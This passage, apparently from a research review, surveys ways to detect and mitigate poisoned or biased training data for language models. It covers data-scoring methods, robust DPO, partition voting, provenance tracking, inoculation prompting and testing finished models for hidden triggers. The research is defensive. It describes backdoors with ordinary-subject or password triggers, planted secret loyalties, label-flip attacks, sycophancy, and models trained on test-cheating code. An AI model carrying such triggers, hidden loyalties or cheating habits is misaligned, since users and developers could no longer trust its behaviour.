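where a is the model's activity and y′ is the answer the model would have written itself. Subtracting y′ makes sense because training on an answer changes little if the model would have written something similar anyway. A flattering answer therefore gets a high score only if it is more flattering than the model's own. Averaging the scores gives a measure for the whole dataset.

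*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of direction with an influence function. Influence functions usually estimate how each example affects the probability of a particular answer, and tend to pick out examples that share that answer's wording. Concept Influence instead estimates how each example affects the model's activity along v. Kowal and colleagues show that the persona-vector score roughly approximates this estimate. An even simpler version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and computes only v · a(x, y).

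They tested these scores on four datasets, covering offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect maths answers. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had an LLM judge rate how evil it was. Concept Influence reduced the rating most reliably. The simpler scores worked well for opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which have little visible connection with evil. Training on only the worst 10% to 20% of examples could make a model much more evil than training on the full dataset.

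Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the persona-vector score and 1,170 with Concept Influence. At those speeds, scoring the 2.4 million examples used to train the chat version of Olmo 3 would take 38 hours with the vector filter, four days with the persona-vector score and a month with Concept Influence. The estimate for Concept Influence excludes a large preliminary calculation. A developer could finish sooner by dividing the work among many machines.

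A competent reviewer checking examples one at a time could have rejected many of the bad ones in these datasets, so the results provide little evidence about aggregate distortion. Rosser and Lee had little success with similar scores for most behaviours in ordinary fine-tuning data. A ranking also puts some examples at the top even when nothing is wrong with the data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives the example of an Olmo model that began to validate users' psychotic beliefs after DPO. The highest-scoring pair favoured complying over refusing, which is consistent with that change, but the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusing. The scores don't explain why the pairs that favoured complying outweighed those that favoured refusing.

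### Predicting changes in Olmo's values

The Olmo study therefore tried to predict a dataset's overall effect. The researchers used sample answers to calculate a direction for each of the 265 values. They also calculated the direction in which each training example seemed to push the model, then averaged these directions over the dataset. They ranked the values by how well their directions matched the average, trained the model, and compared the ranking with the actual changes.

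The method needs a list of values because a single score is hard to interpret. For example, the direction for honesty might contain a general component that almost any dataset matches, so a positive score doesn't mean honesty will increase. The researchers assumed that a value with a higher score would at least rise more than one with a lower score.

The researchers compared three ways of representing an example: the gradient, the difference in the model's internal activity between two answers, and the difference between the answers' text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model. The two answers were the preferred and rejected ones for preference data, and the training answer and the model's own for demonstrations. Most predictions were better than chance. Internal activity worked best for preference data and embeddings for demonstrations. On a dataset of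 buggy code, the embeddings reflected only ordinary programming questions and failed to predict that the model would become less cautious, while internal activity gave a moderately accurate ranking.

The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values rise and fall with refusal, so a method that predicted only whether the model would refuse more or less could get much of the ranking right. The predictions only sometimes did better than that. They failed for the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF because they left out Olmo's own answers, which were safer. Adding the model's own answer to the comparison helped in some cases. The method also doesn't predict how large a change will be.

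Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar and stable predictions. For the Olmo 3 preference data, 1% would be about 2,600 pairs. The researchers take this to mean that the values were spread throughout the data, as a distortion from labellers' shared habits would be. But if someone had reversed only 52 of the 260,000 labels to favour a rare trait, a 1% sample would have a 59% chance of containing none of them.

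### When nobody has named the trait

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) points out that scoring documents against a chosen behaviour can't reveal one the user didn't think to ask about. Its method breaks the gradients of many documents into recurring components, which a person can then inspect. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) describes another method of this kind, GradDiff, and reports that it identified a hidden trait without the trait being specified in advance. The test used data from *Phantom Transfer*, where a teacher model that admires some person, place or institution answers ordinary requests, and filters remove any open mention of what it admires.

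Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, provides some details. The four targets were Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the UK. Each of the 4,000 poisoned answers had a matching clean answer to the same request. GradDiff labelled the patterns it found as US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. Each label fits its target, but none describes the teacher's attitude towards it. British spelling could simply mean that a British person wrote the data, so a developer would need further tests before treating it as a warning.

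Rosser and colleagues also tried to remove the traits, using methods that require knowing what to look for. Replacing suspicious answers with clean versions generally worked better than deleting them. According to Barlark, replacing 1% of the poisoned answers reduced the student's mentions of the target from 63% to 31% with the best method, to 54% when an LLM judge chose the answers, and to 61% when they were chosen at random. If these figures are right, about 40 answers had a large share of the influence. Replacement also adds clean data, which explains part of the benefit, and developers seldom have a clean version of every answer. The methods were slow and expensive, and preliminary tests in more realistic settings gave negative results.

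STIFLE, a method from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), looks for a trait that one teacher model leaves in everything it writes. The teacher writes several datasets on different subjects, and the developer trains a separate copy of the same model on each. Suppose training shifts three copies by 1, 1 and 1 along one direction and by 6, 0 and 0 along another. The second shift has the larger average, but it comes from one dataset and probably reflects a skill that only that dataset taught. The first shift is the same in all three copies, which suggests a trait of the teacher. A harmless habit, such as politeness, would presumably produce the same pattern. STIFLE also needs several training runs, though a developer could do them before training the final model.

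The table compares the methods.

| Method | Must someone name the trait first? | Clean comparison data | What it flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | No | Not needed | The dataset | Scores near zero on random pairs, but prompts can include invented details |
| Data2Behavior | Yes | Needed to allow for ordinary drift | The dataset | None reported on ordinary data, after ignoring small changes |
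| Persona vectors | Yes | Not needed, but uses the model's own answers | Examples, or the dataset's average | Some example always ranks highest |
| Concept Influence | Yes | Not needed | Examples | Some example always ranks highest |
| Value prediction in Olmo | Yes, as a list of values | Not needed | The dataset | Some value always ranks highest, and the direction can be wrong |
| GradDiff | No | Every answer had a clean version in the test | Themes in the dataset | Rate unknown, and a theme may be harmless |
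| STIFLE | No | Needs several datasets from one teacher | A trait shared by the datasets | Likely to include the teacher's harmless habits |

### Real data push in many directions

These successes may not carry over to real preference datasets, because most come from datasets built around one strong hidden trait, while a real one is supposed to change a model in many ways at once. The LMArena votes that Movva and colleagues studied depended heavily on refusals and formatting, and a method that looks for the strongest patterns would report these long before a two-point tilt towards flattery. Hu and colleagues accept that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects, and GradDiff's negative results suggest that the problem is serious in practice.

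The objection is less damaging to SALVE than to Data2Behavior, because SALVE also recovered the trait when Hu and colleagues mixed the teacher's lists with unrelated data. Not all the tests are artificial, either. The Olmo study used real datasets, and its method did somewhat better than chance. It also describes work at Goodfire that listed the features a real preference dataset favoured and found that the list correlated with changes in the model's behaviour. These results show that whole-dataset methods can detect broad tendencies in real data, but they don't establish how often the methods would miss a slight bias, or flag a harmless one, in a dataset that nobody had altered.

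Even a correct finding may be hard to act on. Engels and Nanda suggest that a model may infer from all its fine-tuning data what sort of assistant would have written it, and then adopt that assistant's other traits. If so, removing the examples that most clearly show an unwanted trait would leave the other evidence for that assistant in place.

Dividing the data can make a weak pattern stand out. Hu and colleagues propose splitting a dataset into parts and finding a prompt for each. Suppose all 400 tampered labels in the cover-letter dataset came from a supplier of 1,000 comparisons. Flattery would win 70% of that supplier's comparisons, and even a batch of 256 would reveal the tilt. Tampering spread evenly across all suppliers would not stand out in any part.

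Dividing the data is also risky, because examples can have little effect alone and a large one in a mixture, as Clarke and colleagues found with the number lists that taught a model to answer Michael in German. An average over their mixture would mostly reflect the clean examples, and it couldn't express a rule that applies to one user, though a prompt can. SALVE might find the instruction to speak German in the poisoned lists alone, since it has recovered traits from lists that didn't change a student model, but nobody appears to have tried.

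## Can training or later testing make up for what review misses?

A developer who can't find the tampered examples can still try to limit the harm they do. Some methods make training less sensitive to wrong labels, others restrict how much data one source can supply, and others change or test what the model learns.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference label has the same known chance ε, below one half, of being the wrong way round. Let L be the usual DPO loss on a pair, which training tries to make small, and L′ the loss on the same pair with its label reversed. Their method minimises

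((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

On average, this equals the loss on the original labels. For example, if a model gives the honest choice a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51 with the honest label and 0.92 with the reversed one. At ε = 20%, the formula changes these to 0.37 and 1.06. Four fifths of the labels are honest, so the average is 0.51, as it would be without errors. The correction also increases random error, whose guaranteed limit grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Offsetting this takes about 2.8 times as much data at ε = 20% and 25 times as much at 40%.

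This correction would make the cover letters worse. Random errors pull a preference towards an even split, so correcting for them makes the split more uneven. A developer who assumed 20% random errors would correct the 52/48 split to 53.3/46.7. At β = 0.1, the trained model would flatter 79% of the time instead of 69%.

Newer methods let the chance of an error vary between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates this chance during training, but its guarantee of fast convergence requires a starting model that already reflects people's true preferences. For the cover letters, the developer would need to know in advance that honest people split evenly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed 10% to 30% of labels at random. In 53% to 55% of comparisons, judges preferred the resulting model to one trained by ordinary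 DPO on clean labels. Between 26% and 51% of the method's corrections were to reversed pairs, about twice the share expected by chance. Like a second labeller, such a method would have little evidence of which labels were wrong if a saboteur reversed only close calls.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* deals with cases where an attacker chooses which preference labels to reverse. Its method calculates how far reversing each pair's label would shift training. This shift depends on how much the two answers differ, not on which one was preferred, so the developer doesn't need to know which labels are false. The method then drops the K pairs whose reversal would shift training the most, where K is the most reversals the developer expects.

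The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons, 48,000 of them with reversed labels. When the reversals fell on the pairs with the largest effect, dropping those pairs reduced the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack that aimed for a particular result and chose its pairs differently, the divergence fell only from 0.130 to 0.118. Both tests used the same extra penalty on change. When the attack was small, discarding good data could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also covers only simple models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, and it fails if K is too low. In the cover letters, every pair differs equally in flattery, so the method would have no basis for dropping one pair before another, and the split would stay at about 52/48.

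### One hundred models and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the pattern of errors. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of, say, 100 parts, based only on the example itself. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every answer. Adding or removing one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. If the vote is 70 to 30, changing 19 votes leaves it at 51 to 49, and changing 20 produces a tie. Adding or removing fewer than 20 examples therefore can't change the answer.

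This count assumes that each alteration affects only one part. Editing an example is equivalent to removing it and adding a new one, which may belong to a different part. In that case the vote is safe against only nine edits. With preference data, the developer can avoid the problem by assigning each pair to a part according to its text and ignoring the label. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming that a trigger has no effect unless altered training data taught the model to respond to it.

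Nineteen examples are very few in a large dataset. One per cent of 100,000 examples is 1,000, enough to put ten in every part and, in the worst case, control all 100 votes. Guaranteed protection against 1,000 altered examples would take more than 2,000 models, even if they all agreed, and each would have fewer than 50 examples to learn from. The guarantee also depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test answers against more than 500 added pictures for reading handwritten digits, but against only nine for recognising objects in small photographs. A much better guarantee may not exist, because if the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, voting methods built on the most data-efficient models are already within a constant factor of the best possible.

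Written answers are harder to protect than classifications. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that changing one token changes the context for every later token, and that there are far too many possible answers for models to vote on whole ones easily. Ghitu and Wicker therefore had 20 models vote on one token at a time, with each model trained with DPO on a different part of HH-RLHF. The table gives the results for one-billion-parameter OLMo models when the vote included a run-off between the leading candidates.

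| Altered comparisons | Answers with a guaranteed first token | Average guaranteed length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.1 tokens |
| 3 | 99.6% | 6.6 tokens |
| 5 | 96.3% | 3.7 tokens |
| 9 | 62.0% | 0.8 tokens |

Guarantees are much stronger when the model only has to choose from a short list. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models on 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing which software tool to use. Changing a typical choice to a different tool would take at least 249 altered examples, or 0.5% of the data. Running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

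Voting can also help much more than it is guaranteed to. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to make models mention a particular company, person or topic. The attack worked up to 48.9% of the time on a single model, but no more than 5.7% of the time when 20 models voted. One likely reason is that a majority vote suppresses whatever each model does less than half of the time.

But a vote strengthens whatever each model does more than half the time. A 52/48 tilt spread evenly through the cover letters would appear in most parts. If 100 models each independently flattered 69% of the time, the majority would flatter more than 99.9% of the time.

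Most developers also want to release one model rather than 100. They could train a single model on the winning answers, but the guarantee would not cover that model. The guarantee applies to each answer separately, and a few changed answers in the new training set could affect the model's dispositions.

### Limiting and recording sources

A developer can also limit how much of the data an attacker controls by capping each contributor's share. With a cap of 0.1%, an attacker with ten accounts controls at most 1% of the data. Suppose those accounts always choose the flattering cover letter and everyone else splits evenly. Contributors then choose the flattering letter in 50.5% of comparisons, and at β = 0.1 the trained model flatters 55% of the time.

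A limit on contributors also makes voting more useful. If the developer puts all of one contributor's examples into the same part, ten accounts can affect at most ten of the 100 models. A 70-to-30 vote would still have the same outcome, even if the accounts had altered a total of 1,000 examples.

The limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain, because someone with 40 of them could control 4% of the data. It also has to apply to each subject separately. Otherwise, if a dataset of 100,000 comparisons included 1,000 about cover letters, ten accounts could supply all 1,000 by contributing 100 each, without exceeding the limit.

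Provenance records show where each example came from, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards. They let a developer enforce limits, compare contributors, and remove everything from a compromised source. They should cover models as well as data, since developers often start from a model that someone else trained. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can make coding agents act maliciously.

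Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, is about a more extreme danger than flattery. Its author worries that someone could give an advanced AI system a secret loyalty, which the system would then pass on to its successors. The note describes three levels of protection:

- Under Plan A, companies track all training data in a way that nobody can tamper with, audit the trained model, and prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for another.
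- Under Plan B, they do the same but don't track the data.
- Under Plan C, they only audit the model.

The author suspects that leading companies are at Plan C, but doesn't cite a survey. The author expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run and treats it as a stopgap while companies build the tracking systems for Plan A. The note also suggests that companies restrict access to details of their data filters so that an attacker can't practise against them.

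An accurate record of origin doesn't prove that the data are sound. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that attackers hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious software packages that carried the usual integrity signatures. Someone who takes over a trusted labeller's account could likewise add bad labels with a perfect record of origin.

Neither limits nor records help if honest contributors share a bias. If 1,000 people each choose flattery 52% of the time, the dataset will favor flattery 52% to 48%, however little each person contributes. Limits and records also don't help when a rule selects among honest examples, as with the subsets of Tulu 2.5, where every pair would have had a clean record. Keeping the rejected examples would at least let a developer compare them with the selected ones.

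### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction, during training only, that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and it doesn't require anyone to find the bad examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried it on a dataset of solutions to maths problems in which the correct answer always matched the user's guess. Every solution was right, so a careful reviewer would have accepted each one, but a model trained on them could learn to confirm whatever the user believed.

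Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings, including this one and a dataset of code that cheated on its tests. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four without much loss of the skill they wanted to teach. They suggest this is because a model that already agrees with users when told to has little left to learn from examples of agreement. In line with this, instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better, although the relationship was noisy. Irrelevant changes to the prompts had a much smaller effect.

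The developer has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Wichers and colleagues also found that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect. The method also did not reliably prevent the loss of caution from Dolci. Still, it suits a bias that honest labellers share, because the developer can name the trait without having to attribute it to any particular label.

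The unwanted behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on facts that match Hitler's biography, and inoculated ten of them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then asked the models their name, using the answer format from the training data. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name 31% of the time, while seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. An instruction to be funny when role-playing had no effect on some models but produced the persona 90% of the time in others.

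Anthropic has nevertheless started using the method to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues cite the company's finding that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and they suggest several reasons for the better result. Anthropic's models learn from their own answers, while many of the models Dubiński and colleagues tested learned from another model's answers. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, it later gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Anthropic's training also includes the model's reasoning. In a test with a DeepSeek model, including the reasoning reduced harmful answers from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's evaluations also left out the instruction, so they would not have measured how the model behaves when the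 instruction returns.

Attempts to remove this weakness have had mixed success. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces an ordinary instruction with an invented token. Every tested prompt that contained the token increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the instruction as a backdoor trigger and trains the model to answer as it would without the instruction. Here the developer knows the trigger phrase, which isn't the case when someone else has planted it.

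### Testing the finished model

A disposition can be easier to detect in a trained model than in the data that caused it. Distinguishing the 52/48 split in the cover letters from an even split takes about 5,400 comparisons. If training turns it into a 69/31 split in the model's answers, about 60 answers are enough, with the same error rates. The developer can also measure how often the model flattered before training, which takes much less effort than collecting thousands of trusted labels. Comparing the rates before and after training can reveal a change but can't establish whether it is for the worse. Someone also has to think of testing for flattery, as OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update.

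Looking inside a model can reveal a change that nobody has identified beforehand. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares a model's internal activity on the first few tokens of random web text before and after fine-tuning. The researchers translated the average difference into related words, and also added it to the model's activity to see what the model would write. They gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask the models five questions.

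The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even when it could ask 50 questions. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the agent identified this from the internal differences alone.

Training on narrow datasets made the traces in these models unusually strong. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. General training on chat data left little or no readable trace. The method therefore looks most useful to a company that adapts a finished model with a small specialised dataset, and much less useful to a developer training a general assistant on millions of varied examples.

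Behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger is the hardest to test for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and that in earlier work several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has less than a 10% chance of including it. A trigger such as a secret password might never occur in ordinary prompts.

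Some triggers are ordinary subjects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Forethought proposes experiments in which one team plants a password in a model and another tries to disable the password without knowing what it is. The defenders might teach the model ten other passwords and then train it to ignore them, hoping that it will ignore the hidden one too. They might instead teach it a master password that overrides all the others and include that in every conversation. Forethought's note doesn't report any results.

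The training data can also help testers decide what to try. Dubiński and colleagues think that a tester who hasn't seen the bad data is unlikely to guess the right cues, and Forethought suggests that companies keep all their training data and use it to guide audits. A tester who had read the poisonous recipes would know to ask about fish, but one who had read only the good Terminator's benevolent goals would still have to think of telling the model that the year was 1984.
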